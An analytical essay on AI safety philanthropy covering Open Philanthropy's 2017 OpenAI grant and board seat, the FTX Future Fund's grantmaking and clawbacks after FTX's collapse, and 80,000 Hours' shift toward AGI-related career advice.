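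This diversifies the sources of money more than the judgement behind the grants. If Good Ventures leaves an area, a grantee with three other donors may survive. But if all three take advice from Coefficient's staff, a project those staff misunderstand may be refused by all four funders. The staff seem to recognise this, since the post welcomes independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy.

There is a serious argument for keeping much of the judgement in one place. Muehlhauser notes that his colleagues have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, have seen the results, and learn unpublished information about grantees. He knows of private information that makes him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices, and wonders whether its evaluators would decide the same way with more time and context. A commenter suggested the obvious improvement of having Coefficient tell that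 fund why it had passed over each applicant.

Replacing one expert funder with several less informed ones can get more good projects funded, but also more weak ones. Suppose there are 100 proposals, half of them good. An expert funder who judges 80% of each kind correctly funds 40 good projects and 10 weak ones. If three funders instead decide independently, each is right 65% of the time, and a project needs approval from only one of them, a good project gets funded with probability 1 − 0.35³, or about 96%, and a weak one with probability 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. Together, the three fund about 48 good projects and 36 weak ones.

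With three funders, eight more good projects get funded, but so do 26 more weak ones. That is worthwhile if one of the eight turns out to be as valuable as MATS and the weak ones merely waste money, but not if several of the 26 cause a backlash or speed up dangerous AI research. The calculation also holds only if the expert funds whatever it judges to be good, which did not happen in 2024. Coefficient's knowledge doesn't help a project that its main donor won't support, and Moskovitz wrote at the time that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either.

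Since then he has also begun to give some of his money on the advice of evaluators outside Coefficient. In 2026 he supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round. He also joined the funders of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka set up. An applicant whom Coefficient's staff turn down therefore has another way to seek his money. But if he changes his mind about the field again, those two funders will lose money too.

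## The 2017 grant to OpenAI: paying for influence in an AI company

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old. People in AI safety still argue about whether the grant was a mistake. Critics think the money helped build the company that later released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race. Defenders reply that Open Philanthropy was paying for influence over OpenAI's decisions, and that OpenAI would have raised the money anyway.

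### The terms and the ties

Open Philanthropy set out the terms of the grant in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it saw fit. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

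OpenAI had first asked only about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. It wanted a close relationship with a laboratory trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that could profoundly change society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the best fits. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan well for events ten years away, so it preferred a relationship that would help it react to many possible futures, rather than a bet on one line of research.

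The grant was far larger than any other in the field. MIRI received $3.75 million over three years in October 2017 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*), an eighth of OpenAI's $30 million. According to Hoffman (2017), *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

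The funder and the grantee also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties in its write-up, which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. It also said it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers, but did not say which advisers. If they included Amodei and Christiano, OpenAI's own staff supplied part of the case for funding OpenAI.

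Few people in 2017 knew both AI research and its risks well, so some overlap was hard to avoid. Open Philanthropy talked to other laboratories and safety organisations before deciding, but it didn't publish their views. Readers of the disclosure have reason to be careful with the funder's judgement, but they can't learn from it what someone without those ties would have concluded.

### Did the money matter to OpenAI?

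The case that the grant did harm needs four premises:

1. The money made a real difference to OpenAI.
2. OpenAI's success made AI advance faster.
3. Faster progress raised the risk of catastrophe.
4. The influence that came with the board seat did not make up for the added risk.

Whether the first premise holds depends largely on what the grant is compared with. Campos and Schiff write that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and other donors gave OpenAI $1 billion at its founding, and $30 million is 3% of that. But the $1 billion was a pledge, and a commenter on Hoffman's post pointed out in April 2017 that OpenAI might have had far less than that in the bank. Musk put in $38 million during the first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), so Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths as large as his contribution.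 Critics have also pointed to OpenAI's 2017 cloud computing bill of $7.9 million, about a quarter of its expenses. That implies total spending of around $30 million, and $10 million would cover a third of it.

The grant was large for OpenAI when it arrived, but it may not have changed much. Dustin Moskovitz gave the main reply on whether it made a difference in 2023. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run low on cash sooner and brought forward its next fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, both of which came in 2019, or that its original backers would have given more. He even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed AI down a little.

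One critic answered that research at the frontier is partly luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model, so more money means more draws. With $1 billion already in hand, another 30 draws would raise the chance of at least one success by about a thousandth of a percentage point, because success is almost certain anyway. With only $100 million in hand, the same 30 draws would raise it by nearly ten percentage points:

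0.99¹⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 0.095

Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had watched it raise round after round of funding on a good story and modest milestones. He thought OpenAI could keep going without a major success as long as someone was willing to provide the next $30 million, at any valuation, before its money ran out.

He was defending a grant from his own fortune, but he is probably right on this point. OpenAI had famous founders and no trouble recruiting, and investors have funded many laboratories with fewer advantages. The chance that another funder would have paid, which is p in the formula from the first section, was therefore high. A weaker form of the critics' premise still holds, because replacement money might have come later or on worse terms.

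The same reasoning doesn't apply to the board seat, since no other funder would have put Karnofsky on the board. If the defence is right, the money itself made little difference, but the grant was responsible for whatever influence came with the seat.

Hoffman had already objected to this defence in 2017. He argued that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else in exchange for the seat, which he thought was an endorsement. A year later, someone deciding where to put resources would see OpenAI among the safety groups that Open Philanthropy funded and take that as approval. If the money meant a lot to OpenAI, then Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation that Hoffman believed would increase the risk. Moskovitz later answered that young companies commonly give seats to major early investors, and that Altman's attitude had been that Open Philanthropy was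 welcome to join but didn't have to.

That answer explains why OpenAI offered the seat, but it doesn't rule out harm from the endorsement. In *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs ...*, a 2023 forum thread, one of the grant's strongest defenders named endorsement as its main possible harm, because it may have encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI. He guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, far more than the money had, though he didn't think most of them were there because of the grant. This is one person's guess, but it shows that the grant could have sped up AI by another route even if the first premise is false.

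### Did OpenAI speed up AI, and was that bad?

OpenAI started out behind Google. Altman testified in 2026 that Google had seemed so far ahead that he almost didn't found the company (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Musk once wrote in an email that OpenAI wasn't a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind. Google would have kept building AI without OpenAI, so the premise can only be about how fast the industry moved.

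The critics have a good case here. Campos and Schiff write that leading technology companies increased their investment in AI enormously after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some of that investment would have come within a few years anyway, though nobody can say how many years it would have taken. But the release very likely affected the plans of OpenAI's competitors.

Karnofsky accepts much of the third premise. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 he agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He rejected the conclusion that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he called the question "highly debatable". He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have done similar work in its place.

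ChatGPT also brought the risks to public attention earlier. Within months, prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Safety funders quickly expanded their policy grants. Earlier attention helps if it leads to rules or better research before dangerous systems arrive, but the case for OpenAI is weaker if AI systems improve faster than the precautions.

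People's views on the third premise also depend on how they expect safety research to succeed. Some want to use large language models until the models can do safety research themselves, and the early arrival of capable models does less harm to that plan. Others think making AI safe is so hard that developers should stop until a technical solution is in sight, and they see almost any speed-up as a serious setback.

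Two participants in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs ...* tried to quantify the trade-off. One supposed that the grant had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and thought that was an excellent trade. This participant conceded, though, that the true speed-up was probably much larger. The other leaned toward thinking that a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the same 5%, but was unsure enough to change sides after one decent counterargument.

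The disagreement depends on one ratio, the harm from 1% more speed divided by the good from 1% more focus. The grant is worthwhile unless that ratio is above 5,000 on the first person's numbers, or above 50 on the second person's. Neither person estimated the ratio, and the 5% was also an assumption.

### What the seat led to

Karnofsky had one vote among several. *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI*, another forum discussion, reproduces a list from OpenAI's website of nine directors, three of whom, including Altman, were employees. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to launch the rival company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had disclosed their relationship in 2017 as a possible source of bias. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board the same year Karnofsky left. She had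 no duty to represent Open Philanthropy, though many people regard her seat as a continuation of his.

Little is publicly known about what Karnofsky achieved. Moskovitz said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to prove what any one board member changed, and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. Another forum user recalled a researcher at Open Philanthropy mentioning positive changes that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing. Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that taking part in early decisions had brought benefits, but he didn't name any.

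OpenAI produced influential safety research in its early years. Campos and Schiff credit this to an outlook that Karnofsky shared with Amodei and Christiano, each of whom led OpenAI's safety team at some point. But Amodei and Christiano had both attended the dinner where OpenAI's founders planned the company, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known paper of that period, came out in 2016, so the 2017 grant can't explain it. Both men left after 2020, which removed much of the internal support that a sympathetic director could have drawn on.

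In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one commenter thought this alone had made the grant worthwhile. Another pointed out that the promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, while the computing power used for training was multiplying by about 4.2 each year. If that growth continued, the same amount would be less than a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power by 2027. The announcement came about two years after Karnofsky had left, so any part he played in it was indirect.

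In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had once falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026).

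Neither witness was neutral. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, and Murati runs a competing start-up. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports that the judge said the trial came down to whom the jurors believed. The jurors found only that Musk had sued too late. Still, if Zilis is right, the directors had little say over the most consequential product release in OpenAI's history, the kind of decision Open Philanthropy had paid to have a part in.

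### November 2023

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Gold and Delouya report that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, had spent months gathering evidence. He sided with Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The board had shrunk to six members, and the other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Four votes were the smallest possible majority, so the seat that Karnofsky had once filled may well have been decisive.

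Altman's dismissal lasted only days. Staff pushed back, and many of them had a financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit business. Murati, the interim chief executive, distrusted Altman but wanted him to stay, and she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The company reinstated Altman, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she described as an intimidation tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023).

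Much of the later criticism concerns how the directors went about it. A commenter in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* argued that they acted without preparing the staff or other interested parties, then failed to explain themselves even to the next interim chief executive, who threatened to resign. The commenter thought they lost their legitimacy as a result, and eventually everything else. On this reading, the grant secured real power over OpenAI, but the directors wasted it.

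Others blame the original deal. A participant in the *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread* wrote that effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good enough reason to trust him. The participant added that they had then mostly refrained from criticising him, and that Toner had even apologised for mildly criticising OpenAI in an academic paper. If that is accurate, the seat may have reduced outside scrutiny of OpenAI for years before anyone used it to remove Altman.

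The grant's defenders can fairly point to luck. During the crisis, prediction markets implied a real chance that Altman would stay out. If he had, few critics would now call the influence worthless, so its failure doesn't prove that it was worthless in advance. One person who had supported the grant wrote during the crisis of feeling a sense of doom, and saw a substantial chance that the decision would prove a major blunder and a smaller but real chance that it would rank among the best ever made.

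The evidence for the fourth premise is strong but incomplete. The known benefits are vague, the board apparently had no say in the release of ChatGPT, and its one decisive act failed and led to two safety-minded directors losing their seats. There may have been confidential successes, but outsiders can't give them much weight without knowing what they were. The grant probably failed at its main purpose. It is less certain that it did net harm, because the first premise is weak and nobody has a good estimate of how much Open Philanthropy's support sped things up.

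### What a fair judgement needed in 2017

Open Philanthropy accepts that most of its grants may fail, so a poor result alone doesn't show that this one was a mistake. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how likely Open Philanthropy thought success was and what it would have counted as failure.

Open Philanthropy did plan to review the grant, informally each year and in more depth after three years. It listed three questions: whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did or what Open Philanthropy thought, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. These were sensible questions, but no answer to them would clearly have counted as failure. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed a significant force for reducing risk, "and/or" whether the funder's involvement was helping it become one, so either was enough. In asking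 the second question, Open Philanthropy also treated OpenAI's technical lead as a reason to stay involved, although that lead was what worried critics. Neither the case for the grant nor the follow-up questions addressed the chance that the grant would speed up AI.

Open Philanthropy could have kept a fuller record, starting with how much money OpenAI had in the bank, how likely other donors were to replace the $30 million, and how many weeks or months of progress the grant might add. It could then have checked the first two estimates against OpenAI's accounts and the 2019 fundraising.

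To make the grant's influence on OpenAI easier to judge, Open Philanthropy needed a short list of decisions it hoped to change, with a probability for each. An entry might have given a 30% chance that within three years OpenAI would adopt a rule requiring board approval before any major release. Zilis's testimony would then count clearly against the grant, and if OpenAI had adopted such a rule, Karnofsky could have pointed to it without revealing anything confidential.

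The funder also had to consider what would happen once OpenAI became valuable. Altman testified that he had doubted Musk's promise to give up control over time because, in his experience, the leaders of successful start-ups rarely do. A funder could have applied the same reasoning to whoever ended up running OpenAI. The questions to settle included how many votes it would take to remove the chief executive, whether the staff would accept the result, and who would take over if Karnofsky had to leave. That last problem was foreseeable because he was about to marry into an OpenAI researcher's family.

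Finally, it could have named the changes that would make it publicly withdraw its support. Obvious candidates are a move to a for-profit structure and a major release without the board's knowledge. A threat to leave would have been most effective while OpenAI still valued the endorsement, and less effective as its other funding grew. If Open Philanthropy feared that naming these conditions would harm the partnership, it could have given them in confidence to an independent third party, to be released after the three-year review.

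## The FTX Future Fund: fast grants from a fortune that collapsed

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and committed about $132 million in its first four months. It stopped operating that November, when its donor's company went bankrupt. Grantees lost the money they were still waiting for, and some had to return what they had already received.

### Nine months of giving

Sam Bankman-Fried, the fund's main donor, decided at 20 to make as much money as he could and give it all away. He worked as a trader, then founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Three of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, were also major donors, but their money came from the same group of companies.

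In the fund's launch announcement, its four staff said they planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and could in principle give up to $1 billion. The chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism.

The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and AI was only one of its interests. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments. AI accounted for 76 of them and $20 million, less than went to work on biological and other catastrophes ($30 million) or to effective altruism ($34 million). The staff expected to approve about $25 million more soon.

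The whole team resigned in an open letter on 10 November, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022). They cited possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX and expected many promised grants to go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He denied it, and a jury convicted him a year later.

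### Three ways to find a project

The staff used 2022 to test different ways of giving money away. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports what each had produced so far.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | about $185,000 | 60 grants, $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $26m to $27m | about $385,000 | 15 grants, $5m |
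| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73m | about $2.9m | 1 grant, $5m |

The staff chose the largest grants themselves, and these made up more than half of the money. In AI, though, regranting accounted for most of the grants and about half of the money.

Regranting relies on the idea that a small staff can't know everyone worth funding. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) introduced a first group of 21 regrantors, and by April there were more than 100. Each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects to fund, and the staff approved each recommendation unless they saw a problem. The staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. At least 50 other people could recommend grants through a short form but had no budget.

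The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. Regrantors who used their budgets well could get more money to grant.

One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach also had an offer from a law firm that he had to answer soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted it.

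The open call worked more like a normal grant round. The staff published a list of project ideas and a simple form, advertised on Twitter, and received more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The first reviewers scored each application out of ten. A fifth of the applications scored six or more, and the fund supported 18% of those, or about 61 of the 69 total applications it supported. The first score therefore settled most cases, yet the staff spent much of their time debating borderline ones. They had also asked for projects that could grow very large. They wanted projects that would start small and grow after showing some success, but some applicants requested tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars.

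### What the fund learned from its experiment

The staff liked regranting best. They said they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects the regrantors found, and regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. They had hoped the open call would attract technology founders from outside the field, but most of the applications that interested them came from people already in effective altruism or already working on the fund's causes. The grants the staff chose themselves seemed good, but the staff thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones.

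These findings are useful but weaker than they look. The open call may have failed to reach founders because the staff rushed it. One commenter on the June update doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. Another, who followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed.

Regranting also saved only the staff's own time. More than 100 other people were now searching, and the update gave no estimate of their hours. A project that was new to the staff might still have found money elsewhere. In the same discussion, a commenter urged people hoping for regrants to try the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for similar training and early research.

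The staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without deferring to the regrantor. So only about $6 million of the $31 million depended on trusting an outsider's judgement over their own. The regrantors seem to have been most useful for finding projects. That is a good reason to have them, but it doesn't show they were better judges than the staff.

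Regranting also made it harder for people without connections to get funding. The fund kept most regrantors' names private, which favoured applicants who already knew one. Several commenters supported the privacy because a public list would have brought regrantors too many requests and too much flattery. The open call had partly made up for the disadvantage to outsiders, but the staff had no plans to repeat it soon.

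More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. The staff planned to review the programme thoroughly when its trial ended in the autumn, but FTX failed within weeks of that date, when many projects were still too new to judge.

### Why a bankrupt company can take back a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, a court oversees the division of its remaining assets, called the estate, among the people it owes. If the company gave money away shortly before it failed, less remains for them, so the law allows the estate to demand some of that money back, which is called a clawback.

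American law gives the estate two main ways to recover money. It can challenge payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX began in about mid-August 2022. This rule is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors ahead of the others. The estate can also challenge what the law calls fraudulent transfers, if they were made within two years before the filing, or longer under some state laws.

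A transfer can be legally fraudulent even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can argue either that the company meant to cheat its creditors or that it was already insolvent and got too little in return. A charity will find the second argument hard to answer, because creditors get nothing of value from a gift. Its lawyers might say that the donor gained a better reputation, but the estate can't use that to repay creditors.

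Many grants came from the FTX Foundation, a separate body that was not part of the bankruptcy. That gave grantees some protection, but a bankruptcy estate can sometimes recover money from later recipients as well as the first. Later recipients have a stronger defence if they gave something of value in good faith. A researcher who worked for a salary, or a landlord who provided an office, could probably keep the money even if the charity that paid them had to return its grant.

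Suppose a donor promises a group $1 million for a project that will cost exactly that. The donor pays $400,000 and then goes bankrupt. By then the group has spent $300,000 and has $100,000 in the bank. It will almost certainly not get the remaining $600,000. If the promise was legally binding, the group can file a claim as a creditor, but it may wait years and get little or nothing.

Meanwhile the estate may claim the $400,000. If the group hands over its last $100,000, it can't pay its staff through their notice period, and it may still owe $300,000. If it keeps working, it spends money that it may have to return. To finish the project and repay the estate in full, it would have to raise

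$700,000 + $400,000 − $100,000 = $1,000,000

To finish its work, the group would have to raise enough to cover the remaining costs and the estate's claim, less the cash it has in hand. That equals the original grant, even though the group has already done nearly a third of the work. About 40% of the new money would go to the failed donor's creditors. If the estate accepted half its claim, the group would still need $800,000. Other donors may reasonably prefer to start a new group with no debts.

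### What grantees paid back

Effective Ventures paid the largest settlement reported by any of the groups named here. It consisted of two charities, one American and one British, that housed effective altruism projects including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid about $4.3 million of this, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024), and the American charity paid the other $22.5 million.

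Some of this was FTX's own money. The rest came from donors who had agreed to let Effective Ventures use their gifts for the settlement, so people with no connection to FTX paid part of it.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Habryka, who leads it, says it offered the estate around $700,000, most of Lightcone's assets and cash. The estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer and later sued. Its claim included another $1 million that FTX had paid as a deposit on a property purchase. Habryka says Lightcone never owned that money and that the escrow company still held it, having failed to reach anyone at FTX.

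A commenter asked Habryka why he hadn't returned money that FTX might have stolen. He replied that he probably would have if he could, but Lightcone had nothing left after paying its bills in early 2023 and stayed in debt until about the third quarter. Open Philanthropy had refused his request for money to repay FTX's creditors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's liabilities. He also admitted that he hadn't answered some of the estate's letters. The lawyers he interviewed had advised him to wait, and he now thinks that was a mistake.

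Habryka considers the law unfair to charities. In 1998 Congress gave some protection to donations by individuals, and he would extend it to gifts from foundations or companies. Another commenter pointed out that the 1998 law doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors, so extending it wouldn't have helped much in Bankman-Fried's case. They also worried that a much shorter period for clawbacks would encourage owners of failing companies to give everything to charity at the last minute. A charity also got at least some good work out of the gift, while the people whose money paid for it got nothing.

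That last point is the strongest argument for repayment, although FTX's customers did better than expected. According to Fortune (2025), the estate's advisers found missing assets, the crypto market recovered, and the sale of FTX's shares in Anthropic brought in more than $880 million. Customers got back what their holdings were worth on the day of the bankruptcy, but missed the large rise in crypto prices since. Effective Ventures' whole repayment equals about 3% of the Anthropic sale. Clawbacks from charities therefore made little difference to customers as a group, though they could force a charity to close. Nobody could have known this in 2022, when the estate's advisers thought they would recover only part of what FTX owed.

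Smaller grantees mostly waited. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023), some researchers at leading universities lost money they had been promised, and others tried to repay their grants before a court could order it. In court papers for the American settlement, the estate acknowledged that suing many of the smaller groups and people who had received money through Effective Ventures would have cost more than it was worth.

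The deadline for new suits passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post from early 2025. The deadline didn't protect grantees whom the estate had already sued or who had signed an agreement to extend it. A grantee in New Zealand thought local law might allow a claim for six years, though the sum was probably too small to pursue. Another grantee, whose grant was probably also too small to pursue, gave all of it to charities for the global poor.

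### What grantmakers could have prevented

At least four things went wrong in the fund's collapse, and grantmakers had much more control over some than others.

They could do least about the fraud. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charities knew of the crime. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders have to trust its summary. But a charity was unlikely to uncover what FTX's professional advisers, who had much better access to the company, did not report. Two of those advisers, FTX's former law firm and its auditor, agreed in 2026 to pay $66 million to settle customers' claims, according to The Block's *FTX's former law firm, auditor agree to pay $66 million*.

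Criticism of how the donor was scrutinized is harder to answer. Someone could have doubted Bankman-Fried's honesty, or the way he ran his companies, without knowing of a crime. Effective Ventures concedes that knowledge of the crime isn't the only concern, and it has since tightened its checks on donors. Cryptonewz's *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted ‘Diligently’ Protecting Funds* reports that Britain's Charity Commission found the British charity's trustees had acted "diligently and quickly", but that finding was about their conduct after the collapse.

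University administrators asked some of the most careful questions about the fund. In a comment on the launch announcement, someone at the University of California, Irvine wrote that the university was legally required to confirm the FTX Foundation's charitable status but couldn't. An administrator at Santa Cruz asked for similar details twice, months apart. Forum users downvoted the question, and it apparently received no public answer.

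Good answers would have told grantees which legal entity was paying them, which later affected how easily the estate could recover the money. They would not have exposed the fraud, because a foundation's paperwork can be in order while its donor steals. A grantee could also have asked for an audit of the whole FTX group. FTX's records were so poor that the advisers who took over after the collapse struggled to work out how much cash and other assets it held. If FTX couldn't produce a proper audit, a careful charity might still have taken the money, but it would have had reason to keep more of it in reserve.

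Depending on one funder would have hurt grantees even if FTX had been honest. If a fall in crypto prices had ruined an honest exchange, the promised grants would have disappeared, and the bankruptcy estate could have reclaimed gifts made while the exchange was insolvent. A group could probably survive the failure of a dishonest donor who supplied only a tenth of its budget. Relying on Anthropic's employees and early investors poses a similar problem today, since much of what they plan to give depends on one company's share price.

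This kind of dependence was also hard to see from outside. The Future Fund gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to regrant, so a group supported by both might have thought it had two donors when much of the money came from Bankman-Fried. After the collapse, many grantees needed replacement money at once and turned to the few large funders that were left. Effective Ventures saw a similar risk in its own structure and decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. That stops one project's legal trouble from spreading to the others, but it doesn't diversify their funding.

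Paying grants in full at the start would have helped a little. If the invented group had received its whole $1 million, it would have $700,000 in the bank and face a claim for $1 million. It would still be short by the $300,000 it had spent. But if the estate never sued, as happened with many small grants, the group could finish its project.

Grantmakers had most control over spending habits. On its application form, the fund asked how much a project could usefully spend each year at its largest, and it paid regrantors more for moving more money. But the staff wanted projects to start small, turned down 96% of applications to the open call, and in June thought that few of their regrants looked wasteful. Most regrantors had spent nothing, which also suggests that the payments didn't set off a rush.

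The more serious problem was that the fund promised grants it didn't have the cash to pay. Grantees relied on those promises when they hired people and signed contracts. The staff could have approved only grants already covered by money in an account that FTX didn't control. They would probably have given away less than $132 million by June, and they might have had to turn down someone like Leach. But when FTX failed in November, they would have had the money to pay every grant they had promised, though the estate might still have tried to recover it.

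## 80,000 Hours: steering careers toward AI risk

80,000 Hours gives free advice to people who want their careers to do a lot of good. Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life, roughly. It was one of the projects inside Effective Ventures when FTX collapsed, and its chief executive left to run Effective Ventures' British charity. 80,000 Hours (2025) says the long interim period that followed made ambitious plans difficult. Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024, and the organisation became independent in April 2025. It now concentrates on jobs that might help the world cope with advanced AI.

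80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, according to *Our donors* on its website. More than £20 million came from Coefficient Giving, its largest donor. Most employers on the 80,000 Hours job board also rely largely on grants, so Coefficient often pays for both the adviser and the job. This probably helps 80,000 Hours learn which posts are hard to fill, but it also makes the organisation more likely to share Coefficient's blind spots. 80,000 Hours wrote its guide to grantmaking after several funders said they were worried about finding enough staff, and the guide recommends the career to readers suited to it.

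### From an article to a job

A reader might start with a career review, which describes a line of work, lists its advantages and drawbacks, explains who would suit it and gives a verdict. The review of grantmaking warns that the jobs are hard to get and that refusing people whose careers depend on a grant is stressful. The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024. Videos can reach a large audience much faster. A 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, came out in July 2025 and had 5.1 million views by the time 80,000 Hours reviewed the year.

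Readers can then apply for a call with an adviser, who talks through their doubts, suggests next steps and introduces them to people in the field. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. Its *What should you do next?* quotes a satisfied user who met the chief of staff of SaferAI, an organisation in the field, through an adviser. The user had missed a newly advertised job on job boards, applied for it at the chief of staff's encouragement, and got it within a few weeks.

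The job board listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024 and sent people to them 961,519 times. Some of the jobs involve working directly on a problem, and others mainly build skills and contacts for later. A critic once polled effective altruists on Twitter about this mixture, and 55% of the 140 who voted hadn't known about it and thought it mattered. The critic considered the problem mostly solved after changes in 2023, but wrote in August 2026 that the board had become misleading again.

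80,000 Hours also looks for candidates on behalf of employers. A hiring manager describes the role, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 people, and a headhunter refines the list. In a recruitment notice from August 2026, De Santis reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, and more than 40 placements since 2025. About half of the people whom employers hired for these roles were never in the database. Automation had cut the human work on a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, the team went back to putting more human effort into searches in late 2025, because it had decided that a few excellent lists for the most important employers were worth more than many good ones.

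### The 2025 decision

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but also published advice on global health, climate change, animal welfare and much else. In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that new work would centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisation thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. Few people were working on the risks, and governments had not yet settled on laws for AI.

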